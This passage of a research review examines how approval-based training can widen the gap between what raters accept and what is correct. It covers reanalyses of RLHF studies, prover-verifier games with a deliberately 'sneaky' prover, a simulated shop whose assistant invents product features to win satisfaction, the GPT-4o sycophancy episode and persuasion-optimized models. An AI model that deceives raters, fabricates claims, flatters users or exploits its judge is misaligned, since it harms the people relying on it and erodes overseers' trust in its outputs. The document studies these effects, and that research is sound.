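No one has retested the finding that raters misjudged these outputs, but the reanalysis gives no reason to doubt it. The raters had the passage, the answer key did not depend on what the policy had seen, and the false positive rates came from people's actual judgments. People accepted more of the policies' wrong answers after training, whatever led the policies to write as they did. The experiment still shows that optimizing against an uninformed reward model can produce arguments that fool people who have the evidence.

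The claim that ordinary RLHF causes this has lost much of its support. In the reading task, the policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model it learned from could not recognize one. Training on approval may still have made the wrong answers more convincing, since the fault did not itself produce the arguments, but the fault kept the policy from earning approval by being right. The rise in the false positive rate under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how large the rise would be in a pipeline where correct answers could also earn approval. Chandna and colleagues expect each fault to have enlarged the effect, which seems likely for the reading task.

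The corrected policy's 72% accuracy also limits the harm. It gives 28 wrong answers in every 100, so the gap cannot exceed 28 points. If raters accepted wrong answers at the 70.2% rate measured after the original training, about 20 in every 100 answers would be wrong but accepted, compared with 35 for a policy that is right half the time. This is only an illustration, because no one has asked raters to judge the corrected policy's remaining errors, which might be easier or harder to catch.

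Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific setting, but they see no reason why it would escape the same faults. It may have been affected more, because its reward model also lacked the story during its own training. The evidence that approval training misled people on programming tasks is less damaged, although it comes from ten raters and nobody has repeated that study either.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' reactions, which they distinguish from hired annotators' judgments. But they object to using this experiment to estimate how often or how strongly the incentive takes effect in standard RLHF.

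### A later test without the missing information

No one appears to have repeated the original human study on a corrected policy, and the closest later evidence uses an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker, frozen model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favorable verdicts was the reward. The paper cites Wen and colleagues, without a caveat, as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but flawed outputs.

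Neither of the main faults applies here. The policy saw the whole problem, and the judge saw both the problem and the solution. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. When the researchers used the answer key as the reward instead, the policy reached 77.3% on held-out problems, so it had room to improve by giving more correct answers.

Under the judge's reward, accuracy first rose to a peak of 72.6%. It then fell while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In terms of accuracy *a* and approval rate *p*, it equals

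$$\text{MCC} = (T-F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The MCC fell steadily during training. As long as accuracy and approval are both above one half, the square root grows as accuracy falls and approval rises, so the judge's discrimination must have fallen proportionally more than the MCC.

Adding an opponent that argued against each solution kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7% and did not drop afterwards. This required limiting the length of the opponent's critiques, because otherwise the opponent won nearly every time by writing long ones.

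So approval training can widen the gap even when the policy and the evaluator have the information they need, at least with an AI judge. Unlike in the reading experiment, the policy here improved before it began to exploit the judge, as one would expect when the reward can distinguish at least some right answers from wrong ones.

### Checks before blaming the reward

To test whether the policy had enough information to answer correctly, an experimenter can give its exact inputs, after any truncation, to a capable person or model. The resulting score estimates the ceiling on accuracy. If that ceiling is close to the policy's starting accuracy, flat accuracy during training is no evidence that the reward favored persuasion over truth.

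The reward model needs a similar test. Before training starts, it can score a set of right and wrong answers using exactly the inputs it will receive during training. If its scores don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, it will reward persuasion by default. Testing it on complete examples would miss the problem if the training code leaves out part of the input, as happened here.

Training a control policy on the answer key does not replace either test. Wen and colleagues took their control policies' rise in accuracy as a sign that their implementation was correct, but accuracy on the reading task could have risen by a few points even with the shortened stories. Researchers need to compare the size of the rise with what a policy with full information could achieve.

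Easier checks would also have helped. Logging the share of inputs and outputs that hit a length limit would have revealed the truncation, and counting how often the policy chose each option would have revealed the fixed letter. When a gap appears, changing one part of the set-up at a time shows which part produced it. Here, the most useful missing run would use Llama 3.1 with the whole story and the original prompts, and people would then rate its wrong answers from before and after training.

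## When training on correct answers makes outputs harder to judge

Raters can become worse at judging a policy even when their approval plays no part in its training. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a policy only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems. People with 45 seconds per solution then made "nearly twice as many errors" when judging its work, according to OpenAI's short summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The researchers also tried a second kind of training, which kept solutions "legible", meaning clear and easy to check, but produced only about half the gain in accuracy.

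### Right answers with unreadable working

The policy was a GPT-4-family model that had been only lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text. The problems came from GSM8K and from 100,000 similar examples that ChatGPT had generated. An automatic grader compared each final answer with the known one, and PPO rewarded a match. Apart from a small KL penalty, the reward did not depend on the steps leading to the answer. Solutions grew longer as the policy began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

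Raters judged solutions from before training, from step 3,000 and from step 7,000, along with solutions from the second kind of training. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people and excluded four people who did no better than chance. Each rater worked for at most four hours, without a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess when time ran out. Raters' pay did not depend on accuracy, and they never learned whether their judgments were correct.

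Raters became slower and less accurate. The paper shows their accuracy only in plots, and the main plot's axis runs from 65% to 85%. If errors nearly doubled within that range, the error rate rose from 15–19% to 27–35%. Accuracy fell most on problems that the policy could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Length may explain some of this. At 250 words a minute, a rater can read about 190 words in 45 seconds, so a solution that works through the problem three times may be too long to finish. The researchers set the strict limit on purpose, but they did not test longer limits or compare solutions of equal length. The mix of problems may also matter. In each round, they excluded about a third of the problems because a policy's 128 sampled solutions were either all right or all wrong. As a policy improves, the remaining problems may be harder and the mistakes in their solutions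 less obvious.

### What rater accuracy measures here

Raters saw right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. Their accuracy is therefore the average of the true positive rate, *T*, and the share of wrong solutions they reject, 1 − *F*, which gives

$$T - F = 2 \times \text{rater accuracy} - 1$$

If the error rate rose from 17% to 33%, discrimination fell from 0.66 to 0.34. The balanced sample also prevents raters from scoring well by trusting a policy that is usually right, but it does not show how often they would approve of the policy's ordinary output. The paper counts accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones together, so some of the extra errors may have come from raters rejecting correct solutions they could not follow.

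This affects the perceived-actual gap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the policy trained only on correct answers at about 80%, and that of the policy from the second kind of training at about 60%. If the second policy kept half of the gain, both started at about 40%. Suppose raters make both kinds of error equally often:

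| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Rater error rate | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10 | 7 |
| Right but rejected | 7 | 26 |
| Approval | 43% | 60% |
| Gap (points) | +3 | −20 |

In this illustration, raters are much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they accept fewer wrong answers because there are fewer of them. The gap becomes negative, so someone who looked only for a widening positive gap would miss that raters had become worse at judging answers.

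Raters may also have solved some of the problems themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style math problems, with and without the model's working. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the working helped. Kirchner and colleagues had no answer-only condition, so it is unclear whether the unreadable solutions misled raters or just gave them nothing to use.

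### The prover-verifier game

The second kind of training is a game between the policy, called the prover, and a small model called the verifier. Pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover. Each round of the game has two phases.

First, the verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct. It trains on pairs of solutions using the same formula as an ordinary reward model, but the preferred solution is always the one with the correct answer, regardless of which one a rater would prefer.

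The prover then trains by PPO in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role, it should write solutions that are correct and convincing to the verifier. In the sneaky role, they should be wrong and convincing. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

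A correct solution from the helpful prover therefore still earns −1 if it is less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role, but training went worse. They suspect that solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

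In the next round, a new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions. The old tricks stop working, so the prover has to find new ones, and this took more training steps as the rounds went on. The researchers also trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role, and these also needed more steps against later verifiers.

Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness), and no prover of the same kind could get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response, the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any output for any problem, so it does not guarantee anything about real language models.

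The method also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor.

### Raters on helpful and sneaky solutions

Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the improvement carried over to people, since the training used no human judgments.

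Raters' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started comparatively high and fell over the rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times her age, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it made Shawna 15 instead of 9 and did the remaining arithmetic correctly, giving 75. GPT-4 also rated solutions piece by piece. The average piece became more valid over the rounds but the worst piece stayed bad, so the mistakes were confined to a smaller part of each solution.

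The human evidence on sneaky solutions is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue would have lowered it, so fatigue, rather than the solutions, may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

Researchers prompted the sneaky prover to introduce a subtle flaw, hide it and change the answer, and they rewarded wrong answers over right ones. Wen and colleagues would call this I-Sophistry, because the researchers intended the deception. The setup tests how easily people can be fooled by a model prompted and trained to fool them. Even a better study of the sneaky prover would not measure the effects of ordinary training, which does not reward wrong answers over right ones and so gives a policy no incentive to replace a correct solution with a convincing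 error.

Another variant was closer to ordinary RLHF. The prover had no assigned role, its only reward was the verifier's score, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Rater accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. This result is weak evidence on whether optimizing for approval misled people, because it comes from the same pilot and compares rounds with each other rather than outputs from before and after training.

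### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy that a policy gives up to keep its solutions checkable. By Kim and Lee's figures, it was about 20 percentage points in the original study, where training on correct answers alone reached 80% accuracy and the game reached 60%. Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the tax, because their prover had to reach the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

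Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only on correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. In the game with a verifier, the translator played two roles. As the faithful translator, it had to keep the solver's answer, and as the sneaky translator, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it could avoid it. The solver and translator started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

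| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax fell from 34.7 points to 0.1. The 34.7 points are probably not a fair estimate of the original method's tax, because Kim and Lee changed the method's models, training algorithm and parts of its rewards. They also suggest that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

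Solutions need to be easy to judge as well as accurate, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but shorter solutions are not always easier to check. In their published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 126 for the second day and then answers 168. The sneaky translator shows the same steps but answers 126. Neither shows the addition, which is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

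The solver is also wrong on 43% of problems, and a faithful translator has to present those answers too. During training, the reward discouraged the translator from being highly convincing when the solver was wrong, but in use it isn't told which answers are wrong. There is reason to doubt that rewriting helps, because Zhu and colleagues found that on GSM8K, AI judges became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after models rewrote solutions in a clearer, simpler or more professional style. This held for all three styles and every model tested. Rewriting did help when the rewriting model first compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements. Kim and Lee's translator may learn more than a style because it trains against a verifier, but only a test with raters would show whether that helps people.

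### Legibility in newer models

Newer reasoning models also learn largely from rewards for correct final answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether these models' reasoning is useful to weaker models. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and checked whether a small model could finish the problem when given the opening part of each correct trace. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of the 12 for usefulness.

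There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and ranked first. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation does not establish that rewarding correct answers made the traces less useful. On math problems, a small monitor raised fewer false alarms when checking models whose traces were more useful, so this kind of legibility seems related to checking a solution as well as finishing one. But Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, who may need different things from a trace.

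### Separating the effect of approval

A fall in rater accuracy after training does not by itself show that the policy learned to win approval. Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training and looked at wrong GSM8K answers that AI judges had accepted when shown only the answer. When the judges also saw the working, they caught 72% of these errors from the model before preference training with DPO and 60% from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the wrong solutions more fluent and so more convincing. That is plausible, but they did not test a version trained on correct answers instead, and Kirchner and colleagues' experiment shows that such a version might also have become harder to judge.

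Only a comparison policy trained on correct answers can separate the effect of rewarding approval from changes that would happen without it. Suppose discrimination falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after training on approval, but only to 0.4 after training on correct answers. Two thirds of the fall would then have happened without any reward for approval, and only the remaining 0.1 is evidence that rewarding approval made outputs harder to judge.

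This correction was relatively small in Wen and colleagues' control and close to zero in Zhou's, but it may be larger elsewhere, so a correction measured in one set-up may be wrong for another. Kirchner and colleagues' policy could write freely for thousands of steps, so its outputs had more opportunity to become unreadable than outputs in Zhou's rigid answer format.

Kirchner and colleagues made the opposite omission: they did not train a policy on human approval. People probably dislike unreadable solutions, so approval training might have kept the working clear while making the mistakes more persuasive. Reporting both error rates would help tell these effects apart. Unreadable working should mainly lead raters to reject correct solutions, lowering *T*, while persuasive mistakes should raise *F*.

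## Comparing satisfaction at the time with how the advice turned out

The value of advice, unlike the correctness of a math answer, depends on what happens when someone follows it, and people usually rate an assistant before they find out. In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on feedback given straight after the conversation. The simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied but, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing.

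### Scoring a purchase

In each scenario, a customer wants a certain kind of product and can buy one of three or leave. Every product has a price and eight features. The assistant's hidden table lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a TV, and in some scenarios also wants the cheapest product that meets it. The customer can see the prices in only some scenarios.

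The truth standard is the customer's utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product does not meet the requirement} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

Here *p* is the price paid and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement. If the customer does not care about price, any suitable purchase scores 1.

In one published example, a customer who needs 8K resolution is choosing among three TVs. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but the table does not specify its resolution. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77, and leaving without buying scores 0. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K.

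An assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K. It then recommended B as the cheapest option and claimed, with no basis in the table, that B had 8K too. The customer bought B. Ratings and outcomes are both converted to a scale from −1 to 1, so the top rating of 5 becomes 1. If this customer gave a 5 and the TV lacked 8K, the outcome would score −1 and the gap would be 2, the largest possible.

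### Training on immediate feedback

The policies were the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer during training, so no people took part. It questioned the assistant, chose a product and gave feedback. For each training comparison, it visited two stores and picked the one whose service it judged more satisfactory. The researchers trained each policy on 10,000 of these comparisons, using PPO or DPO, and tested the trained policies on 1,200 scenarios.

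In the tests, the simulated customer rated the service from 1 to 5 and was told to give a 5 only for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information". Including accuracy in the criteria did not help, because the customer could not check the features.

Satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell and turned negative. Liang and colleagues found that Llama 2 trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71, a gap of 1.68. With DPO, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51, a gap of 1.46. No purchase can score below −1, so the PPO average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement.

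In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what the assistant was telling customers. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, unspecified or absent. An AI judge then classified what Llama 3 said about the feature.

| Feature in the assistant's table | Assistant claimed it was present, before training | After training |
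|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so about 73% of the assistant's positive claims agreed with the table before training, but only 39% did afterwards. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it took to be true. These estimates changed less than its claims did, which suggests that the model still had the information but its claims no longer reflected it. False good news earned the assistant better feedback. Persuading customers was not itself rewarded, unlike in experiments that train models to persuade.

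Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one assistant that recommends restaurants and another that recommends online courses. A diner might require fresh pasta, for example, and a student might require a certificate. They report that immediate feedback led to worse alignment than their alternative method in all three settings, but they show the restaurant and course results only as curves, without numbers. All three settings use the same template of eight features, three possible states and a price, so the two added settings provide little evidence about advice with a different structure.

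The harm from training on immediate feedback was smaller and less consistent outside the shop setting. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up content, this training lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries, but only from 58% to 57% on dialogue. On the hallucination tests in another benchmark, TrustLLM, the model's average score went from 0.44 to 0.43.

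### Showing the outcome before asking for feedback

A customer who gives feedback straight after a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can make that prediction more optimistic without improving the purchase. In Liang and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer makes a choice, sees a simulated outcome and only then gives feedback. The evaluator, the policy and the training algorithm stay the same.

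They tried two versions. In partial hindsight, the customer learns about the product they bought, such as whether it has 8K. In oracle hindsight, the customer gets the full information. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Training | What the customer knew when giving feedback | Satisfaction | Utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
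| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Hindsight feedback made utility positive and removed most of the gap. Because the conditions differ mainly in what the customer knew, the immediate feedback probably caused the harm. Satisfaction ended much lower than under immediate feedback, but this is harder to interpret. Customers who have seen the outcome know more when they give their ratings, so the ratings, unlike utility, can differ between the conditions even if the assistant behaves the same.

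With partial hindsight, customers learn only about the product they bought, so they cannot tell whether the assistant concealed a cheaper one. In one published failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. Both options had adjustable racks, but option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain, but its utility was only 770/950 ≈ 0.81.

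It is less clear how well the method works when the outcome has to be predicted. The first version of the paper says the system supplied the true outcome, while a later version attributes the same partial-hindsight figures to outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B. Both could be right if the model read the outcome from the product table, but then it had little to predict. When the assistant's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, PPO gave a satisfaction of 0.49 and a utility of 0.12, so less accurate simulation still helped.

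The paper argues that errors in the simulation do not create harmful incentives, because they do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them. This is a good reason to expect less deception. But a simulator that consistently overrates a certain product would still reward the assistant for recommending it.

### Real participants in the same shop

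Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama 3 trained by DPO using only the simulated customer's feedback, which was immediate for one assistant and given with partial hindsight for the other. The researchers drew ten scenarios from the test set and assigned ten people to each assistant in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, read answers the assistant had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service twice, before and after buyers found out whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

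| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost identically. The difference of 0.05 is well within chance (standard error about 0.14). From these ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the assistants were equally good, although the first left people worse off than buying nothing and the second left them better off. Converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the first assistant's initial rating was 0.37, which is 0.53 above its utility, while the second assistant's was 0.09 below its utility. After people saw the outcome, the first assistant's rating fell to −0.18, very close to its utility.

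Utility is either −1, 0 or a positive number up to 1, so the published averages and standard deviations also limit the share of people who can have bought an unsuitable product. That share must have been between 47% and 52% with the first assistant, and between 6% and 15% with the second. Ratings given before the outcome correlated with utility for the second assistant but had no detectable correlation with it for the first, so a developer could have used them to help judge only the second assistant's advice.

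Although the study had 200 participants, everyone in a given scenario drew on the same prepared answers, so the evidence covers only ten sets of answers. The first assistant's answers contained false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the second's in none. The very small *p*-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, come from tests that compare individual participants, so they are better evidence of how people react to these answers than of how the assistants would behave in new scenarios.

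The study also had no untrained assistant for comparison, so it cannot show whether training raised people's satisfaction. The only evidence that satisfaction rose comes from the simulated customer, which also gave higher ratings than people did. Its satisfaction rating for Llama 2 was 0.95 after DPO on immediate feedback, while people's rating for Llama 3 was 0.37 after the same kind of training. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to apply the simulated gap of 1.46 to people.

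In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios from the training set, choosing between two stores as the simulated customer had done. The majority agreed with the simulated customer every time, and the simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. If the majority agreed with the simulated customer in only 75% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 6% chance of ten matches out of ten. People and the simulated customer could also agree on which store is better without being equally satisfied.

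### What the shop leaves out

The utility rule works because the shop is simple. The customer knows exactly what they need, one feature decides whether the purchase succeeds, and the other seven have no value. Real shoppers can read product listings and reviews or ask someone else, which would expose some false claims. Participants also had assigned requirements and were not spending their own money, so they had less reason to be suspicious than a real buyer. These differences probably make the simulated gap larger than it would be in a real shop.

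Other simplifications could hide harm. The rule gives the same score to a customer who leaves because nothing is suitable and to one who leaves because the assistant failed to mention a suitable product. An unsuitable TV counts as the same loss as an unsuitable phone. No customer's loss can exceed 1, although bad medical or financial advice can do far more damage than a disappointing purchase.

The outcome also arrives at once, whereas the effects of most advice unfold over time. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and that the reward at each step lies between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ. If raters see the first *N* steps after the conversation, the steps they have not seen can change the comparison between two policies by at most

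$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, the bound is nine times the reward range at *N* = 0 and about 1.1 times at *N* = 20. Raters may therefore have to wait a long time before their feedback reliably reflects the outcome. The bound also assumes that raters see what really happens, so any errors in a simulated future add to it.

Researchers can measure real outcomes by following up with people, but this standard is less precise. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers measured well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, and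 relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user and models adjusted to avoid one. The relationship-seeking models made people feel more positive during conversations, by 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with repeated use, and the models did not improve psychological or social health over a month. These results show that, outside a simulated shop, people can feel better during a conversation without being better off later, and that detecting this takes weeks instead of minutes. They do not measure the effect of training models on approval.

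### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT has also had trouble with immediate feedback. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this included flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

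The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions develop over time.

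Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI released the update because users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

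OpenAI's account fits the pattern in the simulated shop, but we can't tell from it how large the gap was. OpenAI doesn't report how much approval rose, or give an independent score of the same responses to compare it with. The testers' impression that something was "slightly off" was a useful warning, but it isn't a rate that can be compared before and after the update.

The account also cannot show how much effect the thumbs-up signal had on its own, because several changes went into the same model. Independent assessors could have scored the responses for accuracy and undue agreement. But to judge personal advice, they would also need to know what happened after users acted on it, which a thumbs-up given during the conversation cannot record.

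## Training for persuasion and checking the facts

Most factual claims can be checked with a web search, whereas finding out how advice turned out can take weeks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025) had 19 language models try to change people's political opinions, then fact-checked the models' claims. When they selected an open model's replies for their predicted effect on opinion, the model became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell slightly. When they trained the same model to imitate persuasive conversations, its accuracy rose and its persuasiveness barely changed.

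### Opinion change against a control group

In the three experiments, 42,357 UK adults recruited online took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, a participant got one of 707 policy positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and answered the same questions again. The model had instructions to persuade them of the position without revealing that goal. A control group had a conversation about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home.

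The persuasive effect is the average final opinion in the persuasion group minus the average in the control group, adjusted for initial opinions. If people who start at 50 end at 60 after a persuasive conversation and at 51 after a chat about cats, the effect is nine points. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later, so the changes were not just politeness toward the model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behavior when models tried to get people to sign real petitions.

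Persuasion is related to approval, because someone who believes a model's claims is more likely to adopt its position. Selecting a system for persuasion therefore rewards some of the same behavior as selecting it for approval. But participants never judged whether a claim was true, and policy opinions can't be scored against a correct answer. People can change their minds because of accurate facts, or while doubting much of what they heard. The study therefore has no approval rate or false positive rate, and subtracting the share of accurate claims from the opinion change would not give a perceived-actual gap. It can, however, show whether the same intervention moves persuasion and accuracy in opposite directions.

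To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% met that standard. The same model's accuracy varied between experiments (GPT-4.5's was 70% in the second and 81% in the third), so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

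### Selecting for effect and imitating examples

The second experiment used the 8 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and two methods of making them more persuasive. Both methods drew on conversations from the first experiment.

One method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict from a partial conversation how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. At each turn, Llama wrote 12 possible replies and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted opinion change. This is best-of-*n* sampling, which does not change Llama itself. By the best-of-*n* formula, choosing from 12 replies moves each reply at most about 1.6 nats from the model's ordinary behavior, or at most about 11 nats over seven replies. That is mild optimization compared with the 112 to 261 nats in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

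The other was supervised fine-tuning, which trained Llama to imitate 9,270 persuasive conversations. To find them, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and their background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction.

They tested each method alone, both together and neither. These are the average effects of adding each one:

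| | Selecting replies with the reward model | Imitating persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | +2.32 | +0.26 |
| Share of claims that were accurate (points) | −2.22 | +4.89 |
| Claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.42 |
| Agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" (0 to 100) | +3.28 | +1.24 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences except the 0.26 points of persuasion from imitation. The 2.32 points from selection are nearly a third of the untreated models' average effect of 7.3 points. Selection raised the smaller Llama's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model was trained on one set of conversations and also worked in new ones, so it had learned something about what persuades people.

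The fall in accuracy is small, about two claims in every hundred. It is slightly uncertain because the researchers calculated accuracy only for conversations with at least one checkable claim, which left out about a quarter of them. The reward model made claims more common, so the remaining conversations may differ a little between conditions.

Agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" is the closest measure here to approval. It rose under the reward model while the share of accurate claims fell, which looks like a widening gap. But the participants may have been partly right about having learned more. If an ordinary conversation has five claims, 75% of them accurate, then adding the average effects of selection gives 6.15 claims, 72.8% of them accurate. The number of accurate claims rises from 3.75 to about 4.5, and the number of inaccurate ones from 1.25 to about 1.7.

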